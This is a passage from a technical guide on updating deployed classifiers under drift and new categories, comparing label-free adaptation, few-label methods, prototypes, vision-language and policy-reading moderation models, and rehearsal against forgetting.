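Label-free methods have improved since then. In *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) trained networks with SwAV and then used pseudo-labels on the same unlabelled data. On the satellite images, average accuracy was 56.5% with ordinary training, 56.8% with pseudo-labels alone, 61.8% with SwAV alone and 65.3% with both. They explain that SwAV strengthens the features that still work under the new conditions, which makes the first pseudo-labels more accurate. They chose their settings without labels from the new conditions.

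These averages can't be compared with the worst-region scores in the table, and the study did not include a run with labels for the new images. The method also assumes that class proportions stay the same, which is false when a new category appears because its share rises from zero.

### How many labels it takes to beat a label-free method

Operators can rarely afford to label all the extra data, so they also need to know how a small number of labels compares with none. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in the Absence of Source Data* (Sahoo, Shanmugam and Guttag, 2020) measured how many labels are needed to match one label-free method.

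Their method leaves the classifier unchanged and corrects its inputs. For each image, a small network outputs three numbers, which set how far to rotate the image and how much to change its brightness and contrast. Training the small network increases

gain = top softmax probability after the correction − top softmax probability before it

The reasoning is that a classifier tends to be more confident on images like those it trained on. No labels are involved.

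Sahoo and colleagues darkened the CIFAR-10 test photographs or reduced their contrast. They trained the small network on 70% of these photographs without labels and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they fine-tuned the classifier (trained it further) on various numbers of labelled photographs from the same 70%. The label-free method beat fine-tuning the whole network on fewer than 1,000 labelled photographs (about 100 for each of the ten classes), and beat fine-tuning only the last layer on fewer than 4,000.

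Adding labels usually improves fine-tuning but doesn't change the label-free method's accuracy. The better the label-free method's assumption fits the shift, the more labels fine-tuning needs to catch up. For example, turning a rotated handwritten digit back undoes the shift completely, and on rotated digits, fine-tuning the whole network needed about 5,000 labels to match the label-free method. Fine-tuning only the last layer did not match it even with all 7,000 labels.

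Overexposed photographs have lost colour that no correction can restore, so the method gained little on them. But even when the method gained little, fine-tuning sometimes needed more than a handful of labels to match it. Under some mild shifts, fine-tuning on too few photographs made the classifier worse than it was before, and Sahoo and colleagues suggest using their method in such cases when there are fewer than 500 labels. Jeon and colleagues' camera-trap updates also lowered average accuracy, even though they used every label collected so far at each site.

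The figure of 1,000 labels is not a general rule, because the researchers created the shift themselves and gave the method the right kinds of correction in advance. An operator whose cameras now face snow or a different forest may not know which kinds of correction the method needs.

None of this carries over to a new category, where label-free recall stays at zero. Labels therefore have an advantage as soon as the updated model recognises any of the category's members. How many labels the operator needs depends on how much recall is useful and how much forgetting is acceptable.

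### Adding a few labels during adaptation

An operator can also combine the two approaches. In active test-time adaptation, the model adapts batch by batch while a person labels a few of the inputs. Each update lowers a joint loss:

total loss = w₁ × (−log p_true) + w₂ × H

p_true is the probability the model gives the labelled input's correct class, H is the average entropy of its predictions on the unlabelled inputs, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. The labelled part is 2.3 when p_true is 10% and 0.1 when it is 90%. Unlike entropy, the labelled part falls only when the model gives the correct class a higher probability.

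*Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang and Ding, 2025) introduces EATTA, a system that needs at most one label per batch of 64 images. To choose which image to label, EATTA adds slight noise to each image's features and picks the one where the model's confidence in its original answer changes most. Wang and Ding argue that images with very uncertain predictions are too hard to learn from in one update, and that the model learns little from images it already classifies confidently. EATTA also favours images whose predicted class is missing from its recent labels.

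The table gives errors on ImageNet-C, the corrupted photographs in 1,000 classes. The model was not reset between corruption types. ETA is a label-free method that minimises entropy only on inputs that pass a filter.

| Method | Labels | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | none | 82.0 |
| Tent | none | 70.9 |
| ETA | none | 56.9 |
| Joint loss, random image | 1 per batch | 60.6 |
| EATTA | 1 per five batches | 59.0 |
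| EATTA | 1 per batch | 53.8 |
| EATTA | 3 per batch | 51.9 |

Labelling one random image per batch gave a higher error than ETA with no labels, partly because the labelled image can dominate the update. The model has often misclassified that image, so its loss has a large gradient, while the unlabelled images included in the loss already have confident predictions and small gradients.

EATTA balances the two parts by weighting each in proportion to the size of the other's gradient. If the labelled part's gradient is nine times as large, its weight is 0.2 and the other part's is 1.8, so both have equal influence. With this balancing, choosing images at random gave an error of 54.7%, so EATTA's rule for choosing images reduced the error by only another 0.9 points. Choosing the image with the highest entropy gave an error of 61.6%.

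At one label per five batches, EATTA also did worse than ETA. Even the successful version, which uses one label per batch, needs about 11,700 labels for a stream of 750,000 images.

### Deciding when to ask for a label

Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026), in *WISE-ATTA*, reduce the number of labels by skipping some batches. Their system uses one rule to choose the batch and another to choose the image:

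- To decide when to ask, it counts the low-entropy predictions in each batch and compares the count with those of up to 250 recent batches. If the budget is one label per two batches, it normally asks when the count is in the top half. The cut-off tightens if the system gets ahead of its budget. For example, if it has used 55 labels after 100 batches instead of 50, it asks only when the count is in the top 40%. If it falls more than one label behind, it asks whatever the count is.
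- To decide what to label, it compares the current model's predictions with those of a running average of its earlier versions. It picks the image on which the two differ most.

The reasoning is that many confident predictions in a batch mean adaptation is going well enough for one correction to be useful, and that a changing prediction means the model is still adjusting to that image. The first rule might work badly for a new category, because a batch with many unfamiliar items would tend to have fewer confident predictions and so be less likely to receive a label.

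The paper's summary reports that WISE-ATTA had an error of 57.2% on ImageNet-K, a set of sketches, with at most half a label per batch, compared with 58.0% for EATTA with one. However, the summary's figures for the competing methods match their averages over three datasets in the detailed results. On the sketches alone, WISE-ATTA's error was 58.0% with half a label per batch and 57.2% with one, compared with 58.2% for EATTA with one. The evidence therefore supports a similar error to EATTA's with half the labels, with little or no gain in accuracy.

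The value of the first few labels depends heavily on which label-free method they are compared with. On the same sketches, going from no labels to one per five batches (about 156 labels for 50,000 images) lowered WISE-ATTA's error from 66.8% to 59.1%. But ETA reached 59.4% with no labels, so much of that gain was also available from a better label-free method.

Labels also have to arrive quickly. Huzaifa and colleagues delayed each label by a fixed number of batches and measured the error of a vision transformer on the sketches. The error rose from 58.0% with no delay to 67.9% with a delay of 50 batches, 71.9% with 100 and 93.0% with 200. By the time a label arrived, the model had changed so much that the correction no longer suited it. The error of a ResNet-50 rose only from 64.6% to 66.2%.

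At 10,000 items a week, 50 batches of 64 would take a little over two days. If annotators take longer than that, the operator could keep their labels for a separate retraining run, since late labels are still correct.

### Pseudo-labels and true labels for malware

Malware detection is a harder test of label-free methods because malware developers deliberately change their programs. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes a system that updates a detector every month using the detector's own pseudo-labels. The system keeps the original labelled files in the training data, which limits how far mistakes can accumulate.

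Malware changes faster than harmless software, so the detector is less confident about it. With a single high confidence threshold, few of the changed malware samples would receive pseudo-labels. ADAPT therefore uses separate thresholds, which for one detector started at 0.97 for harmless files and 0.70 for malware, and adjusts them as average confidence changes. ADAPT also trains on altered copies and blends of examples to make the detector less overconfident.

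The table shows F1 scores for XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees. The last column is for a model that received true labels for all the new files.

| Dataset | Original model | Pseudo-labels (ADAPT) | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, Drebin | 44.9% | 57.1% | 68.3% |
| Android apps, APIGraph | 66.5% | 73.2% | 85.5% |
| Windows files, BODMAS | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
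| Windows files, EMBER | 92.3% | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| PDF files | 97.9% | 98.6% | 99.2% |

Where drift had done the most damage, pseudo-labels achieved about half of the gain from true labels on Drebin and a third on APIGraph. There was little room for improvement on the Windows files. The model with true labels did not use ADAPT's altered and blended examples. This probably explains why ADAPT beat it on EMBER, and it means the table may understate the value of labels.

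Other pseudo-labelling methods were less reliable. One of them, Adaptive Random Forest, fell to an F1 of 29.7% on the PDF files, where every unadapted model scored above 97%.

Alam and colleagues also gave XGBoost 50 true labels a month, about 4% of the monthly apps in Drebin and 2% in APIGraph.

| How the 50 labels were used | Drebin F1 | APIGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random apps | 62.5% | 79.2% |
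| Least confident predictions | 81.3% | 88.7% |
| Least confident predictions, plus ADAPT | 81.7% | 89.4% |

The two tables come from separately tuned experiments, so their scores shouldn't be compared. The model given 50 chosen labels a month scored higher on Drebin than the earlier model given all the labels, which suggests that the settings made a large difference.

In the second table, choosing the apps well added 19 points of F1 on Drebin and almost 10 on APIGraph, while pseudo-labels added less than one. On APIGraph, F1 changed little because pseudo-labels reduced the share of malware missed from 15.8% to 9.6% but raised the false alarm rate from 0.36% to 0.79%. At the dataset's average volume, that is roughly 13 more malicious apps caught and 11 more false alarms each month.

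### Comparisons that leave out the new category

In all the comparisons so far, every input belongs to a class the classifier already knows. This includes malware detection, because a program from a new family is still malware. These studies can measure how well labels or label-free adaptation restore accuracy on known classes, but not how well a model learns to recognise a new class.

The joint loss also can't use a label for a new category, such as "wild dog", until the operator adds an output for it, because without that output the model has no p_true for the label.

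A variation on the hypothetical classifier shows what these comparisons leave out. Suppose drift unrelated to the new category has lowered accuracy on the known classes from 95% to 85%, and the new category makes up 2% of traffic. Label-free adaptation raises accuracy on the known classes to 90%. An update with labels for the new category recognises 80% of its members without further reducing accuracy on the known classes.

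| Response | Overall accuracy | Recall on the new category |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 0% |
| Label-free adaptation | 88.2% | 0% |
| Labels for the new category | 84.9% | 80% |
| Both | 89.8% | 80% |

Adaptation does not help an operator find the new category, although it raises overall accuracy three times as much as the labels do.

Alam and colleagues trained a classifier with 11 fixed classes, ten for malware families and one for harmless files, and tested it on files from malware families it had never seen. After adaptation with pseudo-labels, it labelled only 7% to 10% of these files harmless and assigned the rest to the wrong malware family. Its confidence separated new families from known classes only moderately well, with an AUROC of about 71%.

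This is acceptable if the operator only wants to block malware, but not if the family determines how to clean up an infected computer. The experiment also didn't add an output for the new families, so it doesn't show how much labels would have helped classify them.

### Comparisons that include new categories

The camera-trap study by Miao and colleagues comes closer to the operator's situation. Before they ran their classifier on the 623,333 new images, they tested an update from 26 categories to 41. People labelled the 21.3% of new training images for which predictions had low confidence, and the rest received pseudo-labels.

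| Labels for the new training images | Average accuracy across the 41 categories |
|---|---|
| Their method without human annotation | 69.2% |
| Human labels for 21.3%, pseudo-labels for the rest | 77.2% |
| Human labels for all, ordinary fine-tuning | 75.8% |

The 8-point difference in the first row probably understates what labels contribute when a category is completely new. A model that recognised none of the 15 added categories could average at most 26/41, or 63.4%, even if it made no mistakes on the other 26, so the version that scored 69.2% must have had some information about the added categories.

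The partly labelled version also beat full annotation, by 1.4 points overall and by an average of 4.2 points on the 15 added categories. The method also included a technique for learning rare species that ordinary fine-tuning lacked, so this result doesn't show that pseudo-labels are better than human ones. In fact, the pseudo-labels were wrong for about a quarter of the images from added categories, which no person checked because the model's predictions were confident. The update worked despite these errors, probably because people had correctly labelled the other three-quarters.

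*Active Generalized Category Discovery* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) directly compares labelling a few examples with label-free category discovery. It starts with SimGCD, which uses unlabelled data to train extra outputs for new categories. On ImageNet-100, SimGCD was 29 points less accurate on new categories than on known ones.

The researchers then added labels in rounds. In each round, the system picked about the same number of images to label from every group the model treated as new. It started with images the model classified confidently, because the groups were still unstable, and moved to less certain ones as the groups settled. The model then trained on both the labelled and unlabelled images.

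On photographs of 200 bird species, half of them new, 500 labels (an average of 2.5 per species) raised accuracy on the new species by 25.5 points. On 100 aircraft models, also half new, the same number of labels raised accuracy on the new models by 23.5 points.

Using the labels required an extra step because SimGCD numbers its new groups arbitrarily. If it assigns lions to output 7 but the annotators label them class 6, training on the annotators' number would teach the model to move lions to another output. Ma and colleagues match the two numberings by comparing predictions with true labels, and use a running average of the model to keep the match stable between rounds.

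Their accuracy figures still use the field's standard scoring, so the gains show that the labels helped the model separate the new categories, but not that every output got the right name.

These tests, like other category-discovery benchmarks, also have plenty of new images. For a category that makes up 2% of traffic, a few labels would be enough, but the operator would first have to find examples to label. Finding them accounted for most of the cost in the earlier 300-example budget.

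## Adding the category quickly with a few examples or a written description

With a few labelled examples, an operator can add the new category without retraining the network. The network already turns every input into features, and the examples show where in the feature space the new category lies. Some classifiers take their categories as text, so the operator can add a category by writing a definition instead. Either update can take effect within minutes, and deleting it restores the old classifier exactly.

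### Adding a prototype

The operator averages the features of the labelled examples to get the new category's prototype. The classifier then assigns each input to the class with the nearest prototype.

Suppose a network describes each photograph with two features (a real one would use hundreds). Five photographs of hyenas have the features (−0.5, 2), (1, 2), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (4.5, 2), so the hyena prototype is their average, (2, 2). The only other known class, antelopes, has its prototype at (2, 9). Three labelled photographs of wild dogs, the new class, have the features (5, 1), (6, 3) and (7, 2), so the wild dog prototype is (6, 2).

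The hyena at (4.5, 2) is 2.5 units from the hyena prototype but 1.5 from the wild dog prototype. The classifier labelled it correctly before the update and now labels it a wild dog. Accuracy on the five hyenas drops from 100% to 80%, although no weight has changed and every photograph has the same features as before.

The boundary lies halfway between the two prototypes, which is too close to the hyenas because their features are more spread out. The operator could accept an input as a wild dog only if it is within a set distance of the wild dog prototype. If that limit is 1.41 units, the distance to the farthest of the three examples, the hyena gets its old label back. But three examples rarely cover a category's full range, and the same limit would reject a real wild dog at (7.5, 2). Giving a varied class several prototypes can also help.

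A prototype can take the form of an ordinary output. Expanding the squared distance between an input's features, z, and a prototype, p, gives

‖z − p‖² = ‖z‖² − 2p · z + ‖p‖²

The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest prototype is the one with the highest value of 2p · z − ‖p‖². For wild dogs, this is an output with weights (12, 4) and a constant of −40. The operator can't safely append it to an existing softmax layer because training has set the old outputs to a different scale. Replacing the old outputs with prototypes too is safer, but it requires some stored examples of each known class.

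### A prototype system for malware families

FARM, the system of Guldemir and colleagues, adds prototypes for new families of Windows malware. Its network compresses 1,830 measurements of a program, such as which software libraries it uses, into 32 features. The researchers trained the network on groups of three samples: an anchor a, another member of the same family p, and a member of a different family n. If D is the squared distance between two samples' features, part of the training loss is

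max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + α)

This loss is zero only when the sample from the other family is farther from the anchor than the sample from the same family is, by at least the margin α. Training therefore pulls members of the same family together and pushes different families apart, which is what a prototype classifier needs.

FARM divides each known family into one or more dense clusters and sets a maximum distance for each. A sample beyond the maximum distance for every cluster goes into a buffer. Once the buffer holds 10 samples, FARM searches it for a dense group of at least 10, and searches again whenever another sample arrives. The average of the first such group becomes a new prototype.

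Once FARM's prototype has assigned 100 samples to the new family, FARM retrains the network on them together with the original training data. The new samples therefore have pseudo-labels rather than labels assigned by hand.

Guldemir and colleagues trained FARM on eight families and then introduced eight others, one at a time, with 500 samples of each. The table shows four of the new families and the average for all eight.

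| New family | Flagged as unfamiliar | F1 with a prototype | F1 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| imali | 100% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| hupigon | 93% | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| virut | 86% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| vobfus | 20% | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Average of all eight | 84% | 0.85 | 0.94 |

With a prototype, FARM averaged about 0.98 precision and about 0.77 recall. Almost everything it assigned to a new family belonged there, but it missed nearly a quarter of the family's members.

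Vobfus had the lowest score because it often installs fareit and zbot, two of the known families, and the network gave all three similar features. When the researchers trained the network without fareit and zbot, vobfus formed a separate cluster. A prototype can use only the distinctions that the network already makes, but retraining can teach the network new ones. Retraining on all the families together raised recall on vobfus from 0.45 to 0.98.

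More examples helped, but most of the gain came between one and five. In a separate test where the system had to tell all eight new families apart, accuracy was 64.9% with one labelled example per family, 74.5% with five, 76.8% with ten and 77.8% with twenty. Averaging should produce this pattern. If the examples are independent, the typical error in a prototype's position shrinks in proportion to 1/√K for K examples, so five examples remove more than half of the error that one example leaves. After that, most of the remaining mistakes probably come from families that overlap in the feature space, which a more accurate average can't separate.

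### What happened to the known families

FARM's average F1 on the eight known families was 0.97 before any new family was added. Guldemir and colleagues did not report the same figure after adding one, and they state that they did not explicitly measure forgetting. The high precision on new families is indirect evidence that FARM matched few samples from other families to the new prototypes, but precision also depends on how common each family is in the test data.

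In the invented classifier, a prototype with 77% recall would correctly label 154 of the 200 new items each week. If it also labelled 1% of the 9,800 known items as new, it would mislabel up to 98 items that had been labelled correctly, and more than a third of its "new" labels would be wrong.

The one-at-a-time test also made clustering easier than it would be in use, because the researchers knew which samples came from old families and which from new ones. FARM flagged 32% of newer samples from the families it already knew, because those families had changed. In a live stream, these samples would enter the same buffer as samples from new families, and an analyst would have to decide whether a cluster is a new family or a new version of an old one. Adding prototypes for the changed versions raised average F1 on the known families from 0.90 to 0.95, so this method can also repair ordinary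 drift.

### Adding a category by name

With a vision-language model such as CLIP, the operator adds a category by adding a phrase to the list of labels. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Its developers trained both on captioned pictures, so that a picture and its caption produce vectors pointing in similar directions. To classify a photo, the model compares the photo's vector with the vector for each phrase, such as "a photo of a spotted hyena", and picks the phrase with the most similar vector.

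Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.27 to the phrase for hyenas and 0.31 to a newly added phrase for African wild dogs. CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before applying softmax, so if these are the only two phrases, it assigns a 98% probability to wild dog. Before the new phrase was added, it assigned 100% to hyena because that was the only option.

The phrase's vector is a prototype made from words, and the model can wrongly match members of a neighbouring class to it in the same way. This is consistent with Miller and colleagues' finding that adding many extra labels made such models worse.

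*SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes moderation systems that compare images with written policies in this way. But a single vector poorly represents a rule with exceptions, such as a ban on pictures of guns unless the guns are in a museum.

### Models that read a written policy

A policy-reading model works well for rules with exceptions. It is a language model, often one that also accepts images, that receives the full set of rules with every item. It returns a verdict and, in some systems, the rule that the item breaks. Adding a category means adding a paragraph to the rules, and this paragraph can follow the same template as instructions for human annotators.

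Content moderation is the main use so far. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two openly available models that interpret a developer's own policy each time they classify something. In March 2026, OpenAI added ready-written policies for protecting teenagers, which developers can paste in to add a set of categories (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

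The models are based on an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, this tool lets the company change a policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often launches a new model under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about how people use the model.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* also notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working from a policy alone, especially on complex risks, so there is still a reason to keep collecting labels.

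### Why some models ignore the policy

A model might not use a definition included in its input. If every training example comes with the same policy, the policy text doesn't help predict the answer, so the model can learn to classify without it.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same images under five policies, ranging from one that allowed everything to one that prohibited even a kiss. QwenGuard-7B, a model trained for one set of safety rules, scored 84.6% on the benchmark built around those rules but 32.8% across the five policies. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model of similar size, scored 48.7% across the five.

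The researchers also trained the general-purpose model further on one policy at a time. After ordinary training on the most permissive policy, it labeled every image safe and scored zero on the other four policies. This is an extreme case, since every training example had the same answer. Training on the strictest policy raised its score on that policy from 70% to 84% but lowered its score on the most permissive one from 47% to 41%. Piao and colleagues' own method, which uses reinforcement learning and edited pairs of images, scored 49.4% overall, less than a point above the model without extra training.

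Varying the policy during training gives the model a reason to use it. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, trained a text-moderation model on 167 policies from 19 different sets of categories and included only some of a set's policies in each prompt. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, trained on pairs in which the image is the same, but one policy allows it and the other prohibits it. Part of their loss is

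max(0, m − [s(block | prohibiting policy) − s(block | allowing policy)])

where s is the model's score for blocking the image and m is a margin. The loss falls to zero only when the prohibiting policy produces a clearly higher score. Since the image is identical, the model can't achieve this by recognising suspicious content. Removing this term lowered the average F1 of their larger model from 76.9% to 59.2%.

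### Tests with changed policies and added rules

Song and colleagues tested models on 2,000 combinations of an image and a set of policies, using 265 images. Besides accuracy, they measured how often a model correctly answered both cases in a pair where changing the policy reverses the correct answer. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer in both cases, so it gets only one right.

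| Model | Accuracy, policies like those in PolicyShiftGuard's training | Accuracy, held-out policies | Pairs right, held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0% | 50.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.1% | 53.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 68.9% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.1% | 78.3% | 55.9% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3% | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| People | 88.0% | 90.0% | not reported |

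Llama Guard 4 almost never changed its answer correctly. PolicyShiftGuard's accuracy fell by 16 points on the held-out policies. Gemini was more accurate on those policies, but PolicyShiftGuard still got more pairs right. An operator adding a category is also using a policy the classifier wasn't trained on, so results on policies like those in training would be too optimistic.

Newer general-purpose models may do better. GPT-6 Astra scored near-perfectly when Wu and Xiao gave words new meanings, which suggests that the strongest models now follow stated definitions well. However, that test used text and simpler rules.

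*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the addition of a category. In 500 of its examples, the old rules allowed the content and a newly written rule prohibited it. In another 500, the new rules covered other things and the content remained allowed.

| Model | Newly prohibited content caught | Allowed content left alone | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.0% | 94.4% | not reported |
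| SingGuard, immediate answer | 54.2% | 89.2% | 0.43 |
| SingGuard, reasoning only when unsure | 56.3% | 91.3% | 0.67 |
| SingGuard, reasoning through each rule | 57.0% | 91.6% | 7.28 |

Catching 57% of the new category is a large improvement over a fixed classifier, which catches none, but false alarms matter more when the category is rare. At these rates, SingGuard would catch 114 of the hypothetical classifier's 200 new items a week and wrongly flag about 820 other items. Ordinary traffic may be easier to classify than the test examples, so there could be fewer false alarms.

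Xu and colleagues tested SafeVision on eight categories that they describe as absent from its training data, including gambling, cults, guns and cocaine. Each model received a definition and four written examples, but no example images. The 8-billion-parameter version of SafeVision performed about as well as general-purpose models and much better than two specialised moderation models. However, the training data had a category for weapons and substance abuse, so guns and cocaine were new only as separate categories.

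The smaller SafeVision model, with 2 billion parameters, tended to assign images to its old categories even when the prompt defined new ones. Written examples didn't fix this. They helped the larger version, but its performance declined with more than four examples.

### When a description is not enough

A written description helps only if the model can recognise the features it mentions. A model that has seen many animals can probably use a description of a wild dog's round ears and patchy coat. But describing a new machine fault as a particular vibration pattern helps little if the model has never processed data from that machine. None of the tests above covers such a case. Song and colleagues' held-out policies set new boundaries for familiar risks such as nudity and violence, and most of Xu and colleagues' new categories are common subjects in photographs.

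Labelled examples and a prototype are more promising than a written description when the signal is unfamiliar, or when experts can recognise members of the category but can't explain how. This holds only if the network's features separate the new category from the old ones.

Some category boundaries are hard to describe, even for familiar subjects. Song and colleagues found that many models did better on nudity and violence than on regulated goods, privacy and brand safety, where the answer depends on small details and exceptions. Bai and colleagues warn that ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting rules can produce inconsistent decisions. In Song and colleagues' test, people who read the policies disagreed with the reference answers about one time in ten, so some of the models' errors may come from unclear rules or wrong reference labels.

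A policy-reading model can be too slow or expensive to use even if its answers are good. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared text-moderation models on policies from 20 categories excluded from their own model's training. They ran the models on four data-centre graphics cards.

| Model | F1 | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (fixed categories) | 73.7% | 0.8 |
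| WildGuard (fixed categories) | 77.5% | 1.4 |
| AdaGuard, no written reasoning | 86.6% | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B (general-purpose) | 88.8% | 3.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low reasoning effort | 86.7% | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high reasoning effort | 77.7% | 63.0 |

The fixed-category models did fairly well even though they weren't designed to follow new policies, probably because much of the prohibited text was harmful by any standard. The scores therefore overstate how much of the task depends on reading the definition. More reasoning made gpt-oss-safeguard slower and less accurate, but SingGuard improved slightly with it, so an operator should test the setting with less reasoning first.

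Taking a few seconds per item is practical at low volume. SingGuard's slowest setting would process the invented classifier's 10,000 weekly items in about 20 hours. A platform with a million images a day would need about 84 copies of the model running continuously if each handled one image at a time, or five at the fastest setting. It could keep its existing classifier for most traffic and send only flagged items to the policy-reading model. It could also have people check a sample of that model's answers, then use the answers to train a small classifier.

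### Labels for testing the update

The operator still needs the test set described earlier to measure how well a new prototype or definition works, and should run the classifier on it before and after the change. This check is as necessary for a model that reads a written policy as for one that uses prototypes, because new text can affect decisions about old categories. In an experiment by He and colleagues, reordering the categories in the prompt changed many labels.

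In the earlier annotation budget, 300 training examples cost $750, while a test sample large enough to measure recall to within 8 points cost $5,000. Replacing the training examples with a written definition therefore saves only about 13% of the labelling cost. The larger benefit is time, since the operator can start using the definition while people are still labelling the test sample.

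## Incremental updates, full retraining and the forgetting of old classes

A prototype can separate a new category only if the network's features already do. When they don't, as with the malware family vobfus, the operator has to change the network, either by training the existing model further (an incremental update) or by full retraining. Both can lower accuracy on the known classes. In the invented classifier, a drop of about 1.6 percentage points in that accuracy cancels the gain from catching 160 of the 200 items from the new category each week.

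### Why training only on the new category causes forgetting

Suppose the operator gives the network an eleventh output and trains it only on the 300 labelled examples of the new category. Training reduces the loss −log p_y, where y is the correct class. The gradient describes how the loss changes with each class's score, z:

gradient on z_i = p_i, for every class except the correct one

gradient on z_y = p_y − 1, for the correct class

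Each gradient descent step on an example of the new category raises that category's score and lowers every old class's score in proportion to the probability the model gave that class. The score of the old class that most resembles the new category therefore falls fastest.

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a wild dog a 95% chance of being a hyena and a 5% chance of being a wild dog. The gradients on those two scores are 0.95 and −0.95. A training step changes the scores by changing the final layer's weights, so it also changes the scores of other photographs with similar features. Suppose the scores of a hyena photograph move half as far, and the network was originally 88% sure that it showed a hyena. Once training has raised the wild dog photograph's chance of being a wild dog to 95%, the network gives the hyena photograph a 72% chance of being a wild dog.

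In ordinary training, hyena examples correct this. When the network gives a hyena photograph only a 28% probability of being a hyena, the gradient on the hyena score is −0.72, and the update raises the score again. If every training example is a wild dog, nothing raises the hyena score, and the network can reach a low loss by answering "wild dog" to everything.

The earlier layers also change. They compute features that all the classes share, so adjusting them to suit wild dogs also changes the features computed for hyenas and antelopes. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar, 2026) cites evidence that the layers nearest the output contribute most to forgetting.

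*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) cites an image-classification study in which Shen and colleagues (2024) updated models in stages. By the tenth stage, models updated without any old data were about 17 points less accurate than a freshly trained model, while those that reused all the old data nearly matched it.

Tree-based models can avoid much of this forgetting. Zhou points out that an operator can refine only the leaves that examples of the new category reach, without storing any old examples.

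### Rehearsal with stored examples

Rehearsal puts old examples back into the training data. The usual loss is

α × (average loss on stored old examples) + (1 − α) × (average loss on new examples)

with α normally set to one half. The old examples supply the upward push on old scores that training on the new category alone lacks.

The operator has to store those examples, and research benchmarks usually allow very few. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, note that a common limit is 20 examples per class, or about 4% of the training data. They argue this limit makes little sense for most operators, because storing a terabyte costs less than $25 a month while a server with eight data-centre graphics cards can cost over $30 an hour. According to *No Forgetting Learning* (2025), 20,000 images at a standard size take up about 3 gigabytes uncompressed. Storing them at Cho and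 colleagues' price would cost about eight cents a month. Privacy rules are a better reason than storage costs to discard old examples, for instance if they are medical scans.

Saving disk space can also take a lot of computing time. *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* (2026) compares methods that learn the 1,000 ImageNet classes in 100 steps.

| Method | What it stores | Disk space | Training time |
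|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | Real images | 12.9 GB | 39 hours |
| DER++ | Real images and the model's earlier scores for them | 12.6 GB | 83 hours |
| ProtoCore | Compressed artificial examples | 1.2 GB | 253 hours |

ProtoCore saves almost 12 gigabytes but takes more than six times as long to train as iCaRL.

The number of old examples in each update matters too. *SuRe* (2025) describes experiments with language models that learn a series of tasks and keep 300 old examples. Final accuracy was 73.4% with one randomly chosen old example for every two new ones, and 66.6% with one for every sixteen. Choosing old examples to which the model assigned low probability added 0.9 points at the higher ratio and 1.7 at the lower one. For image classifiers, however, Tamajo and colleagues report that a random sample with equal numbers from each class does about as well as the popular method of choosing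 examples near each class's average.

Cho and colleagues added the CIFAR-100 classes in ten steps and found that storing more old examples for rehearsal reduced forgetting but also lowered accuracy on the newly added classes. If the operator mixes 300 new examples into an archive of 30,000 old ones, the new category makes up only about 1% of the training data. Training also takes longer as the store grows.

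One remedy resets the least active weights to their pretrained values partway through training, then averages the model's weights over the remaining steps. It matched or beat more elaborate methods with a quarter to a third of the computation. Even plain rehearsal beat those elaborate methods once it had enough stored examples.

### Distillation and weight penalties

An operator who can't keep old examples can keep the old model and use it for distillation. The old model scores each new training example, and the loss penalises the updated model for changing the relative probabilities of the old classes. Suppose the old model gives a photograph of a wild dog a 90% chance of being a hyena and a 10% chance of being an antelope. The updated model can give it 95% for wild dog, 4.5% for hyena and 0.5% for antelope. This satisfies both parts of the loss, because the correct new class gets a high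 probability and hyena is still nine times as likely as antelope.

Weight penalties discourage changes to the weights that mattered most for the old classes. In elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the penalty is

(λ / 2) × Σⱼ Fⱼ × (θⱼ − θⱼ,old)²

θⱼ is a weight, Fⱼ measures how strongly the old classes' predictions depend on it, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss if its importance Fⱼ is 10, but 0.0125 if Fⱼ is 0.1. The operator stores the old weights and one importance value for each, which together take up about twice as much space as the model.

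Neither method trains the updated model on examples labelled as hyenas. The eleventh output is new, so it has no old weights to protect and no scores from the old model to match. Training therefore does little to keep that output low on hyenas.

This is probably why rehearsal tends to do better. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars, 2025) cites a 2023 comparison by Prabhu and colleagues in which standard rehearsal outperformed the other methods when computing was limited. Distillation and weight penalties are still worth trying alongside rehearsal, or when the operator can't store old data.

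### Correcting for unequal class sizes

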